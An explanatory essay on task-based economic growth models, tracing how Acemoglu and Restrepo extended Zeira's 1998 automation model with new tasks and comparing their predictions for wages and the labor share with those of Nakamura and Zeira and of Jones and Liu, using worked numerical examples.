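# Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework as an extension of Zeira's 1998 automation model

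## Zeira's 1998 model: machines replace workers where wages are high

In the task framework, economists divide production into tasks, units of work that either people or machines can do, and model automation as machines taking over tasks that only people could do before. Joseph Zeira, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built a model of economic growth on this idea in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later kept his tasks and his rule for when a machine replaces a worker, and added a second kind of innovation, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. Much of the interest in both models comes from what happens to the labor share, the fraction of income that workers receive, which falls to zero in the long run in Zeira's model but need not in Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

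The rental rate of capital, R, is the cost of using one unit of capital for one period. A firm that owns its machines also bears this cost, through wear and the interest it could have earned elsewhere. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input or task replaces another when relative prices change. If it is below 1, the two are complements, so when one becomes more expensive, buyers cut back on it only a little and it takes up a larger share of their spending. If it is exactly 1, they cut back just enough to keep the shares unchanged, which makes the calculations easiest.

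The Solow residual is the part of output growth that additional labor and capital do not explain. Suppose capital earns a third of income, capital per worker grows by 3 percent a year, and output per worker grows by 2 percent. The extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of that growth (a third of 3), and the remaining point is the residual. Economists usually interpret the residual as technical progress.

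The economist David Champernowne had modeled production this way in the early 1960s. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, call his model the first task-based one. Zeira added a labor market that sets the wage, and growth over time.

### When a machine replaces a worker

In the model, making the final good requires a fixed set of tasks. Each invention is a machine for one task. In a 1995 discussion paper, an earlier version with nearly the same title, Zeira says the machine does the same job as the workers it replaces. The machine reduces the labor the task requires but increases the capital, so a firm has to decide whether the labor saved is worth the extra capital. The 1998 model takes the inventions as given and determines who will use them.

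The answer is a comparison of costs. If one machine does the work of one worker and costs k to buy, using it for a period costs R × k, and the firm chooses the machine only where

R × k ≤ w,

with w for the wage. Take a machine that costs 20, in a place where capital rents at 10 percent. Using it costs 2 per period. Where the wage is 2 or more, firms install it. Where the wage is 1.5 they ignore it, however well it works, because a worker does the same job for less.

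In Zeira's model, firms respond to higher wages by switching production methods one task at a time, and the wage determines how many of the possible machines they adopt. In the standard textbook account, firms keep a single production method and use a little more capital when labor becomes more expensive. Alesina and Zeira (2006), in *Technology and Labor Regulations*, illustrate the model with parking attendants, who are common in New York but rare in Paris, Frankfurt and Milan. They argue that European labor regulation keeps the wages of low-skilled workers high and so gives firms a reason to mechanize low-skilled work.

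Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2017) tested the idea with data in *Technology and Labor Regulations*, a later version of that study. They measured regulation by employment protection laws, union membership and collective bargaining coverage, and compared it with capital, productivity and patents in high-skill and low-skill sectors. The results broadly fit the prediction that stricter regulation shifts technology toward low-skill work. This indirectly supports the adoption rule, but regulation can also affect investment in ways other than through the price of labor. Acemoglu had earlier offered such an explanation for Europe's heavier use of capital.

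### Why the same invention widens the gap between countries

Zeira's two main results are that firms adopt labor-replacing inventions only in countries with high productivity, and that adoption then amplifies productivity differences between countries. Both follow from the cost rule when two countries have access to the same machine.

Suppose that people do every task at first, and that one country produces 2.5 units of output per worker while another produces 1.5, because of differences in climate, roads or institutions. All income goes to labor, so wages are also 2.5 and 1.5. Capital rents at 10 percent in both countries because it can move across borders. Someone then invents machines for half of all tasks. Each machine costs 20, so renting one costs 2. Firms in the first country switch to machines because the same work costs 2.5 in wages, while firms in the second keep their workers because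 the wage is only 1.5.

How much the first country gains depends on how the tasks combine. In the simplest case the elasticity of substitution is 1 and firms spend equally on every task. Output is then a productivity factor (2.5 here) times the geometric mean of the quantities of all the tasks. Call output per worker Y. Workers leave the automated half and crowd into the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labor it had. On each automated task firms spend as much as on any other, and at a price of 2 that buys Y/2 units. So

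Y = 2.5 × √(Y/2) × √2 = 2.5 × √Y,

which gives Y = 6.25. Output per worker in the productive country has gone from 2.5 to 6.25, while in the other it is still 1.5. A gap of 1.7 to 1 has become a gap of more than 4 to 1, and nothing about the two countries' underlying productivity has changed. Half of the new output goes to pay for the machines, so the gap in wages grows less, from 1.7 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1.

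The poorer country can still adopt the machines later. If better roads or schools raise its productivity from 1.9 to 2.1, its wage rises above the price of the machines. By the same arithmetic, output per worker then goes from 1.9 to about 4.4 once the machines are in place. Zeira suggested that the model could help explain periods of rapid growth as well as divergence, and a threshold like this is one way it can do so.

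The amplification can start from a small difference. Zeira had already stressed in 1995 that small differences in underlying parameters could produce large and persistent gaps in output. Alesina and Zeira illustrate this with a version that has many machines at different prices. They order the tasks from 0 to 1 by the cost of mechanizing them and set the cost of the machine for task i at 1/(1 − i), which rises without limit as i approaches 1. Firms then automate every task up to the point I = 1 − R/w. If the model's two sectors are merged into one, the automated fraction equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of productivity to R.

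If one country automates half its tasks and another automates 60 percent, the second country's underlying productivity is only about 10.5 percent higher, but its wage is 25 percent higher and its output per worker 56 percent higher. The exact figures depend on the assumed machine prices, and the gap would be smaller if those prices rose faster from one task to the next. The more productive country would still have higher wages and more automation, because higher productivity raises wages and higher wages make it profitable to use machines for more tasks.

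### Higher wages, smaller share

In the productive country from the first example, automation leaves twice as many workers in each remaining task, which by itself would halve the wage. But total output is 2.5 times as large, and since firms spend the same amount on every task, spending on each remaining task is also 2.5 times as large. The wage therefore rises by a quarter, from 2.5 to 3.125.

Zeira's model differs most from the common fear of machines in that plentiful machine work in some tasks makes human work in others more valuable, because the tasks complement one another. Alesina and Zeira give the example of an accountant who hands her calculations to a computer and becomes more productive at the rest of her job. But the model describes the economy after displaced workers have found other tasks, and it assumes that workers are identical and can do any task. It therefore leaves out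 workers who can do only the tasks that machines take over.

By raising the wage, the first round of automation makes further automation profitable. Suppose a machine for another quarter of the tasks costs 30, so that using it costs 3. No firm wanted this machine at the old wage of 2.5, but every firm wants it at the new wage of 3.125. The table shows how the country changes over both rounds.

| Fraction of tasks automated | Wage | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Labor share |
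|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 3.13 | 31 | 6.25 | 50% |
| 3/4 | 3.26 | 98 | 13.02 | 25% |

The second round raises the wage much less than the first, because a machine that costs 3 is only slightly cheaper than a worker who costs 3.125. Output still doubles, because the country now uses three times as much capital. Whether the loop continues depends on how fast machines get more expensive and how productive the country was initially. In *Machines as Engines of Growth*, Zeira (2006) added the invention of machines to the model and showed that the loop can sustain growth forever, but only where general productivity is high enough.

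The last column of the table holds the long-run problem. When firms spend equally on every task, the division of income is a matter of counting tasks. If machines do a fraction I of them, the owners of capital receive I and workers receive

labor share = 1 − I.

Labor's share of income is one half at I = 1/2, one quarter at I = 3/4, and approaches zero as I approaches 1. Nothing in the model offsets this decline, because the set of tasks is fixed and automation only moves tasks from workers to machines. The wage in the table never falls, and workers get richer in absolute terms even as nearly all income goes to the owners of the machines.

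Nakamura and Zeira name this prediction as one of two shortcomings of the 1998 model. It does not match the historical record. Zeira puts the shares of labor and capital at a fairly steady two thirds and one third over two centuries of growth, while machines took over spinning, weaving, hauling and much other work. In a column on their research, Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that labor's share has declined slightly in recent decades, to around 60 percent of GDP. A drop of that size could fit a model in which automation lowers the labor share, but it is hard to reconcile with one in which nothing offsets the effect of two hundred years of automation.

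Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, find a further conflict with the historical record by putting a simple form of the model into a standard growth setting, where people invest a constant fraction of output. Growth in output per worker then settles at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth of general productivity and α is capital's share of income, which rises with automation. If g is 1 percent, output per worker grows 1.5 percent a year with a capital share of a third, 2 percent with a half and 4 percent with three quarters. Automation should therefore have raised both the growth rate and capital's share. Aghion and colleagues point out that neither rose in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

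The second shortcoming that Nakamura and Zeira name is that the model implies a Solow residual of zero, while empirical studies find a positive one. If firms bring in each machine just when the wage reaches the cost of using it, the machine and the worker cost the same, so replacing one with the other saves nothing. (In the table, the machines came later, when the wage was already above that cost, so each one saved money.) Output per worker still grows as firms install more machines, but an economist doing the accounts would attribute all of the growth to the extra capital, leaving a residual of zero.

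Nakamura and Zeira argue that one way to remove both shortcomings is to drop the fixed set of tasks and let new tasks for labor keep appearing.

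## What Acemoglu and Restrepo kept and changed: automation against new tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) also drops the fixed set of tasks. Its new tasks are new versions of existing ones. A static version of the model, which takes the amount of capital and the state of technology as given, is enough to show how automation and new tasks affect wages and the labor share. In the full version, capital accumulates, and firms choose between looking for ways to automate tasks and looking for new tasks.

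### Which tasks machines take over

Acemoglu and Restrepo order tasks by an index i that runs from N − 1 to N, with the newest task at N. The range always has length 1, so each new task replaces the oldest one still in use. For example, when N rises from 1 to 1.1, the tasks between 0 and 0.1 drop out and those between 1 and 1.1 come in.

Engineers know how to automate the tasks up to a point I, and only people can do the rest. One unit of capital does one unit of any task that engineers have learned to automate. One worker does γ(i) units of task i, and γ(i) rises with i, so people are more productive in newer tasks. A unit of task i therefore costs R if capital does it and W/γ(i) if a worker does it, with W for the wage. Firms use capital for an automatable task where

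R ≤ W/γ(i).

Take a rental rate of 1, a wage of 3 and γ(i) = 1 + 4i, with tasks running from 0 to 1. At task 0.2 a worker does 1.8 units, which makes labor cost 1.67 per unit, and capital is cheaper. At task 0.7 a worker does 3.8 units at a cost of 0.79 each, and labor is cheaper. The two cost the same at task 0.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo write Ĩ for the task with equal costs, which is the one where γ(Ĩ) = W/R. Firms automate every task up to

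I* = min(I, Ĩ),

which means that either knowledge or cost can be the limit. If engineers can automate tasks up to 0.3, firms automate all of them and would automate more if they could. If engineers can automate tasks up to 0.7, firms stop at 0.5. An invention that moves I from 0.5 to 0.7 then has no effect on output, wages or anything else, because no firm uses it. Zeira's low-wage country ignored its machines for the same reason. At a wage of 4 and the same rental rate, Ĩ would be 0.75, and firms would use the invention in full.

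Most of the results concern the case in which knowledge limits automation, so firms use each new automation technology as soon as it exists. In *Modeling Automation*, a short companion article, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) consider an improvement in the machines themselves when cost is the limit instead. This improvement raises Ĩ, but labor and capital cost almost the same in the tasks that switch to capital, so the switch itself hardly changes output. The machines already in use also get better, and on balance the wage rises.

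### Zeira's model as a special case

| | Zeira (1998) | Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Combines many tasks | Combines many tasks |
| Worker or machine? | Whichever is cheaper | Whichever is cheaper |
| Effect of a higher wage | More machines pay for themselves | More machines pay for themselves |
| Set of tasks | Fixed | A moving window: each new task replaces the oldest |
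| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 1 in the simplest case | Any positive value, σ |
| People's productivity | The same in every task | Higher in newer tasks |
| Inventions | Given | Given in the static model; in the full model, research responds to profit |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call Zeira's model a special case of theirs. Comparing the two sets of equations gives the restrictions that recover it: hold N at 1, set σ to 1, take inventions as given, and make people equally productive in every task. Zeira's machines also differ in price from task to task, while capital in *The Race between Man and Machine* does every task it can do equally well. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for such differences in the companion article, where capital's productivity can vary by task. A machine that costs k in Zeira's model then corresponds to capital with a productivity of 1/k. With N = 1 and σ = 1,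 output is

Y = B × (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I),

where K is capital, L is labor and B collects the productivity terms. Zeira's productive country, with half its tasks automated, had machines that cost 20, a general productivity of 2.5 and about 31 units of capital per worker. B is then 2.5 × √(1/20), or about 0.56, and the formula gives the same output per worker as before, 6.25.

Zeira himself disputes one of these changes, the moving window. Nakamura and Zeira add new tasks but keep all the old ones. They argue that human needs grow but seldom disappear, and that people still raise wheat, barley, olives and figs, as they did in ancient times. They also argue that a firm would lose profit by giving up an old task, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks in their model is above 1, so having more kinds of tasks raises output.

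That argument depends on the elasticity. If tasks are complements, adding one without removing another makes the same labor and capital cover one more necessary step, and no firm would want it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's window allows for new tasks even then, because the number of steps stays the same. The window also fits their description of a new task as a new version of an old one. For example, someone still has to move goods across a city, but the work has changed.

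### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

When σ is 1, the labor share is again a matter of counting tasks. People do those between I and N, so

labor share = N − I.

If N = 1 and I = 0.3, labor receives 70 percent of income. If engineers learn to automate another tenth of all tasks and firms adopt the machines, I rises to 0.4 and the labor share falls to 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss the displacement effect. Automation also lowers the cost of production and so raises output, which increases the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do, a gain called the productivity effect.

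The wage equals the labor share times output per worker. With employment fixed, a fall in the share from 70 to 60 percent cuts the wage by a seventh if output stays the same. Output has to rise by 16.7 percent, to 70/60 of its old level, to keep the wage unchanged. If it rises by only 10 percent, workers are poorer even though the country is richer. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, people work less when labor's income falls relative to capital's, so automation also lowers employment.

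If N then rises from 1 to 1.1, the tasks between 0 and 0.1, which machines did, disappear, and people take up the new tasks between 1 and 1.1. Machines now do the tasks from 0.1 to 0.4 and people do those from 0.4 to 1.1, so the labor share returns to 70 percent. This reinstatement effect raises the wage by 16.7 percent even if the new tasks add nothing to output, and by more if they do. Automation and new tasks therefore both raise output, but they move labor's share of income in opposite directions.

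Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the labor share for any elasticity:

labor share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ρ^(1 − σ)).

Γ is the task content of production, the share of tasks that labor does, adjusted for how productive labor and capital are in them. Automation lowers it and new tasks raise it. When σ is 1 it is simply N − I. The other variable, ρ, is the cost of capital relative to the cost of labor, after allowing for technology that makes either of them more productive across the board:

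ρ = (R/A_K) / (W/A_L).

A_K and A_L stand for factor-augmenting technology, which makes capital or labor more productive in every task it already does. Such technology can change the labor share only through ρ, and the effect is small when σ is near 1. With Γ at 0.7, ρ at 1 and σ at 0.8, the labor share is 70 percent. Halving the relative cost of capital raises it to about 73 percent. Lowering Γ to 0.6 instead, with ρ still at 1, reduces it to 60 percent.

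### Why automation is not just better capital

The distinction matters because many economists had treated automation as factor-augmenting technology. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, and separately William Nordhaus, modeled it as an improvement in capital, while James Bessen modeled it as an improvement in labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo work out what each approach implies for wages.

If capital becomes 1 percent more productive, with the amounts of capital and labor fixed, the wage changes by

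s_K/ε percent,

where s_K is capital's share of income and ε is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Both are positive, so the wage always rises. With a capital share of one third and an elasticity of 0.7, a 10 percent improvement in capital raises output by about 3.3 percent and the wage by about 4.8 percent. The labor share goes up. It would go down only if the elasticity were above 1, as Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated from differences between countries, but most estimates lie between 0.5 and 1.

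A 1 percent improvement in labor changes the wage by 1 − s_K/ε percent. The wage falls only if the elasticity is smaller than capital's share, which is around 0.3 to 0.4. In the same example, a 10 percent improvement raises the wage by about 5.2 percent and output by 6.7 percent, so workers gain even though the labor share falls a little.

With plausible parameter values, then, neither kind of technology can lower wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this a defect, partly because they had found that industrial robots reduced both wages and employment in local labor markets in the United States. In the task model, automation can lower wages. It also lowers the labor share whatever the elasticity ε, because it changes what capital can do. An economist who looked only at ε could therefore expect capital-intensive progress to favor labor and then see the labor share fall.

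Whether a robot automates a human task or deepens existing automation depends on what it replaces. A welding robot that replaces a human welder raises I. A faster model that replaces an old welding robot does not change I, but makes capital more productive in a task it already does. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. The faster robot displaces nobody and raises the demand for labor in the rest of the factory.

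### So-so technologies

The displacement effect depends on how many tasks machines take over from workers, and the productivity effect depends on how much money this saves. The worst machines for workers are therefore what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which are good enough for firms to adopt but not much cheaper than the workers they replace. A self-checkout machine that costs a supermarket almost as much as a cashier would be an example. It takes over the cashier's task but saves too little to create much demand for labor elsewhere.

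The unit-elasticity example shows how large the saving has to be. If I rises by a small amount, output rises by that amount times the natural logarithm of the ratio of labor's cost to capital's cost in the task that switches. The table applies this formula to the move from I = 0.3 to I = 0.4, with capital and employment fixed. The savings are averages over the move because wages and the rental rate change during it.

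| Average saving on the newly automated tasks | Change in output | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1% | −13% |
| 50% | +7% | −8% |
| 80% | +17% | +1% |
| 90% | +26% | +8% |

In this example, even machines that do the work at half the cost lower the wage by 8 percent. Workers gain only if the machines cut the cost by nearly four fifths or more.

The harm to wages in these numbers is large in good part because the capital stock is fixed. In Zeira's productive country, the first machines saved 20 percent at the old wage, and the wage rose by a quarter. Firms there could rent as much extra capital as they wanted at the same price. Here, capital for the newly automated tasks has to come from the others, which raises the rental rate by about 35 percent in the first row of the table. The table describes the economy before investment has had time to respond, and more capital would reduce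 the harm to wages.

The result does not depend on an elasticity of exactly 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo give an example with an elasticity of 0.7 in which people and machines are equally productive in every task. In this example, automation lowers the wage over a range of capital-output ratios that includes the American ratio of about 3.

Firms can also adopt machines that save them money without lowering costs for society. A tax subsidy for equipment lowers the rental rate that a firm pays, so firms adopt some machines only because of the subsidy. They also adopt such machines when the wage is higher than the value of what the displaced workers could do elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this excessive automation. It tends to involve so-so technologies, since firms would adopt a machine that was far cheaper than a worker even without these distortions.

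### People must be better at new tasks

For automation and new tasks to go on side by side, firms must find both worthwhile at the same wage and the same rental rate. Automating the next task pays if capital does it more cheaply than labor, that is, if R < W/γ(I). A new task replaces the oldest one, which capital does at a cost of R, so it pays if people can do the new version for less, W/γ(N) < R. Together the conditions require

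γ(I) < W/R < γ(N).

With a rental rate of 1 and a wage of 2, automation and new tasks are both profitable if a worker produces 1.5 units of the next task to be automated and 2.5 units of the newest one. Labor then costs 1.33 per unit in the first task and 0.80 in the second, compared with 1 for capital. The faster labor productivity, γ, rises from old tasks to new ones, the wider the range of wages at which both kinds of innovation are profitable.

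If people were equally productive in all tasks, with γ equal to 1 throughout, firms would automate only if the wage were above R and adopt new tasks only if it were below R, so they would never want to do both at once. The race in the title therefore depends on the assumption that γ rises.

People have an advantage over machines in later tasks in Nakamura and Zeira's main model, as they do in Acemoglu and Restrepo's, but for a different reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are more productive in later tasks. Nakamura and Zeira assume that workers are equally productive in every task, but that the machines for later tasks are more and more expensive, without limit if automation goes on forever. New tasks are still worthwhile in their model because they add to the old ones, and greater variety raises output.

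The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that people would keep such an advantage. He did not expect new industries to employ everyone who wanted a job, and he compared workers to horses, which machines had made redundant in the early twentieth century. Trucks and tractors took over hauling and plowing, and no new work emerged that horses could do better than engines. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks.

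The reply is plausible as a description of the past, when people did move into new kinds of work, but Acemoglu and Restrepo do not derive it from their model. They assume that γ rises and that machines cannot do any new task at first, and the reinstatement effect follows from those assumptions. If machines could do new tasks as soon as they appeared, and more cheaply than people, firms would use machines for them too, and a rise in N would not change the labor share.

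## What keeps the labor share stable in the long run, and what sends it to zero

In the static examples, much of the harm to wages came from holding the capital stock fixed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's full model, households save, so capital can grow after a round of automation. This growth changes the effect on wages but does not restore the labor share lost to automation.

### Saving brings the rental rate back

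Households put money into capital only if the return makes up for the wait. Call their discount rate d, the rate at which they mark down consumption for coming a year later. (Acemoglu and Restrepo write it as ρ, which already stands for relative costs above.) In a growing economy households also expect to be richer later, which makes them less keen to save, so they want an extra return of θ times the growth rate g, where θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. The rental rate must cover depreciation, δ, as well. In the long run, then,

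R = d + θ × g + δ.

With d at 3 percent, θ at 1, growth of 2 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, R is 10 percent. If automation pushes the rental rate above that, saving earns more than households require, so they build up capital until the rate falls back to 10 percent.

The table shows the long-run effects of the so-so machines that raised I from 0.3 to 0.4, saved an average of 10 percent and cut the wage by 13 percent. The elasticity is 1, employment is fixed, and every starting value except the labor share is set to 100.

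| | Before | Capital still fixed | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Rental rate | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Capital | 100 | 100 | 164 |
| Output | 100 | 101 | 123 |
| Wage | 100 | 87 | 106 |

These machines would have saved 28 percent at the original prices, but the jump in the rental rate used up most of that. Once the rate falls back, owners of capital earn the same return per unit as before, so the saving goes to labor, whose quantity has not grown. Any machine that is cheaper than a worker at the long-run rental rate therefore eventually raises the wage. But the labor share stays at 60 percent, because people still do fewer of the tasks.

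The recovery takes 64 percent more capital in this example. It also requires that the extra capital not lead to further automation. In *Capital and Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) stresses that the usual link from more capital to higher wages depends on technology staying the same. If more capital leads to more automation, wages can fall.

### Four long-run paths

On a balanced growth path, the growth rate, income shares and the rental rate are all constant. To get one, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people's productivity rises at a steady rate A from each task to the next, so γ(i) = e^(A × i). If N and I then advance at the same speed, people keep leaving their oldest tasks for new ones they do better, and the economy grows as if labor became more productive every year. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that balanced growth requires aggregate technical progress to take this form.

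Let n = N − I be the range of tasks that engineers cannot yet automate. *The Race between Man and Machine* takes the paths of I and N as given in Proposition 4 and finds four possible outcomes, separated by three thresholds for the discount rate, d_min < d_mid < d_max.

| Long-run path | Discount rate | State of technology | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | d < d_mid | Engineers can automate every task | Zero |
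| Mixed, knowledge is the limit | d_min < d < d_max | I and N advance together, with n large enough for both kinds of innovation to pay | Constant |
| Mixed, cost is the limit | d_mid < d < d_max | Engineers can automate more than firms find worthwhile | Constant |
| No automation | d > d_max | New tasks keep arriving | 100% |

The discount rate matters because patient households supply capital cheaply. With an elasticity of 1 the thresholds are easy to work out. Let B be the output that a unit of capital would yield if machines did everything. Then d_mid is the discount rate at which R equals B:

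d_mid = B − δ − θ × g.

Suppose B is 9.5 percent and A is 0.4, which makes people about 49 percent more productive in the newest task than in the oldest. With the growth and depreciation rates used above, d_mid is 2.5 percent, d_min is 0.8 percent and d_max is 4.6 percent.

At a discount rate of 3 percent, firms would stop automating once people did only about 51 percent of the tasks, even if engineers knew how to automate more. New tasks would keep raising the wage, and firms would adopt the idle machines one after another. At 2 percent, the outcome depends on technology. If n stays large enough, the labor share is stable. If engineers learn to automate everything, output becomes proportional to capital and grows by 2.5 percent a year, faster than before. A worker can then earn no more than the cost of the machines that would do the same work. That cost grows by 2 percent a year in this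 example, so the wage keeps rising while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

### Why research can correct itself

Proposition 4 does not explain why automation and new tasks would advance at the same speed. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this in their full model, where both compete for a fixed number of scientists, who work on whichever is more profitable. Either kind of innovation earns more profit the more it lowers costs.

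Suppose a burst of automation cuts the share of tasks done by people from 70 to 60 percent, with a discount rate of 3 percent. Once capital has adjusted, the wage is nearly 1 percent higher. But people are 4 percent more productive in the next task to be automated than in the one that was next before. The effective cost of labor there, W/γ(I), is therefore about 3 percent lower, so replacing people saves less.

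| Tasks that people do | Saving from automating the next task | Saving from a new task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.1% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 6.5% | 19.2% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 3.4% | 18.6% | 5.5 |

New tasks also become slightly less profitable because the wage has risen, but the profitability of automation falls much more. Scientists move to creating new tasks, N advances faster than I, and the labor share recovers.

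The last column shows where it stops. Suppose, for simplicity, that scientists care only about the current saving, and that a scientist can automate three tasks in the time it takes to create one. Both kinds of work then pay equally well when people do 70 percent of the tasks. If automating becomes permanently easier, so that a scientist can automate 5.5 tasks in that time, the economy settles at 60 percent. Corollary 2 states that research undoes a temporary burst of automation, but that the labor share stays permanently lower if automating becomes permanently easier relative to creating tasks. A decade of decline in the labor share is not enough to tell which of the two has happened.

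Proposition 6 gives the conditions for the correction. The discount rate must be above d_mid. There must also not be too many scientists, because they would make growth so fast that firms would expect steep wage increases and hesitate to invest in tasks for people. Finally, automating tasks must be easy enough relative to creating new ones. If it is very hard, nobody automates, and in an intermediate range there are several balanced growth paths, so the same parameters are compatible with different labor shares. Where the mixed path is unique, Acemoglu and Restrepo prove in general only that the economy returns to it from nearby. They prove that it returns from any starting point only for the special case θ = 0, in which households do not mind uneven consumption.

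Cheap capital can prevent the correction. In the example, a discount rate of 2 percent lowers the rental rate to 9 percent, below B. As the share of tasks done by people falls from 70 to 50 percent, the saving from automating the next task stays near 19 percent, while the saving from a new task drops from 6 percent to zero. Below 50 percent, each round of automation raises the wage by more than people's advantage in the next task, so the next round saves even more. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2016), an early version of the paper, included this outcome, in which machines take over every task if capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run.

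In Debraj Ray and Dilip Mookherjee's *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2022), the labor share falls toward zero without any technical progress. Physical capital accumulates faster than human capital, so machines become cheaper relative to wages. Firms automate more and more, and no new tasks emerge to stop the process. Wages can still rise without limit, much as in Zeira's 1998 model.

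### Adding new tasks and keeping the old ones

In Nakamura and Zeira's model, where machines for later tasks cost more and more, automation can continue only if wages keep rising. This can happen in two ways. Either the number of tasks for people grows faster than the number of automated ones, which leaves fewer workers in each task, or the labor share goes to zero.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Nakamura and Zeira assume that the labor share has a positive lower limit, citing its historical stability, and derive from this that unemployment due to automation fades away. In their model, people who lose a task to a machine spend one period looking for another. If the elasticity is 2, machine costs rise by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent increase in automated tasks, and automated tasks grow by 1 percent a year, then tasks for people have to grow by 1.5 percent a year, and each year's automation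 displaces a smaller fraction of workers than the last.

This result about unemployment rests partly on the assumption that the labor share is stable. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge this, writing that "no one knows for sure" what the future holds and that unemployment from automation may persist if the share does go to zero.

The effect of cheaper machines shows how much the argument depends on its premise. Suppose that machine costs in the example are such that capital's share can approach one third but never exceed it. If the price of every machine halves, this ceiling rises to two thirds. If the price falls by two thirds instead, the ceiling disappears. Nakamura and Zeira reply that machine costs cannot fall that far because the labor share would reach zero, but this assumes that the labor share cannot reach zero, which is the point in question.

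The version published in the *Journal of Economic Growth* in 2024 has a better answer. Nakamura and Zeira add a research sector, let the interest rate adjust, and derive the positive labor share from the model. Workers save for old age out of their wages, and these savings finance the next generation's machines. If labor's share went to zero, there would be too little saving to sustain the growth that the rest of the model generates, so the share must stay positive. This argument depends on the savings coming from workers, since owners who reinvested their profits could finance machines without workers' savings. Nakamura and Zeira report, however, that their main result, on unemployment, does not depend on their particular assumptions about saving.

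Nakamura and Zeira reject the moving window, but they add that tasks "don't seem to disappear over time, but rather change". This is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's description of a new task as a new version of an existing one. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether new work adds to the variety of what the economy produces or replaces an older way of producing it.

### Better machines instead of new tasks

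The labor share can also be stable with a fixed set of tasks, if the tasks are complements. Aghion and colleagues suggested this, and Jones and Liu built a full model of it in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024). In their model, all technical progress is in machines, which take over more of the tasks and get better at those they already do.

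A complement that gets cheaper takes up less of total spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price of a task raises the quantity that firms buy by only 41 percent, so they spend 29 percent less on it. Agriculture is the familiar example. Farm machinery made food cheap, and farming's share of the economy shrank. Jones and Liu get a simple formula:

capital share = β / Z,

where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do and Z is an index of how good the machines are. If β is 0.4 and Z is 1.2, capital receives a third of income. Automating another tenth of all tasks would raise that to 42 percent, but if Z rises to 1.5 at the same time, it stays at a third. With an elasticity of 0.5 this takes machines that are 56 percent more productive. Balanced growth requires β and Z to grow at the same rate, and in the later part of their paper Jones and Liu let firms' research spending determine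 both.

People end up doing an ever smaller set of tasks but still receive a constant share of income, because those tasks are the bottleneck. Output per worker grows at the rate the set shrinks, divided by 1 minus the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a set that shrinks by 1 percent a year gives growth of 2 percent. Jones and Liu use the same reasoning to explain why computers have had a limited effect on overall growth. The cost of a calculation fell enormously, which by itself would have made computing a tiny part of the economy, but computers kept taking over more tasks.

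If machines improve more slowly while automation continues, labor's share and growth both fall. Faster automation also lowers the share, so the two causes are hard to tell apart without looking at growth.

*Understanding Growth Through Automation*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes another way the labor share can stay stable without new tasks. If automation costs vary across tasks in one particular pattern, displacement and higher productivity offset each other, and income shares stay constant along a balanced growth path. Production as a whole then has the Cobb–Douglas form, the standard textbook function with fixed income shares. Since only one pattern works, the explanation depends on having good reasons to expect costs to follow it.

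### What evidence could decide between them

The three main explanations differ in ways that are measurable, at least in principle.

| | Elasticity between tasks | Fraction of tasks that people do | Labor share when existing machines get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Any | Constant | Rises if the elasticity is below 1, falls if above |
| Nakamura and Zeira | Above 1 | Rises toward 100% | Falls |
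| Jones and Liu | Below 1 | Falls toward zero | Rises |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is the most useful number to know, and existing estimates fit neither of the models that rival Acemoglu and Restrepo's well. Nakamura and Zeira cite two studies, by Goos and colleagues and by Gregory and colleagues, that put the elasticity between tasks within industries at about 0.9. That is below the value their model requires, though they argue that the elasticity for the whole economy should be higher. An elasticity of 0.9 also weakens Jones and Liu's mechanism, which has less effect as the elasticity approaches 1. Suppose that automation lowers the task content of production from 0.7 to 0.6 in Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the labor share. To keep the labor share at 70 percent, the cost of capital relative to labor has to fall by 59 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, by 89 percent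 if it is 0.8, and by 99 percent if it is 0.9. Computing has become cheaper by more than that, but buildings and vehicles have not. Jones and Liu rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, most of which are below 1, but the required fall in the cost of capital depends heavily on how far below 1 the elasticity is.

Counting tasks would separate the three explanations even more sharply, because the fraction of tasks that people do is steady in one, rising in another and falling in the third. But it is hard to decide what counts as one task. If a warehouse worker used to carry boxes and now supervises the robots that carry them, supervising could be an additional task or a new version of the old one, and the count depends on which definition is used.

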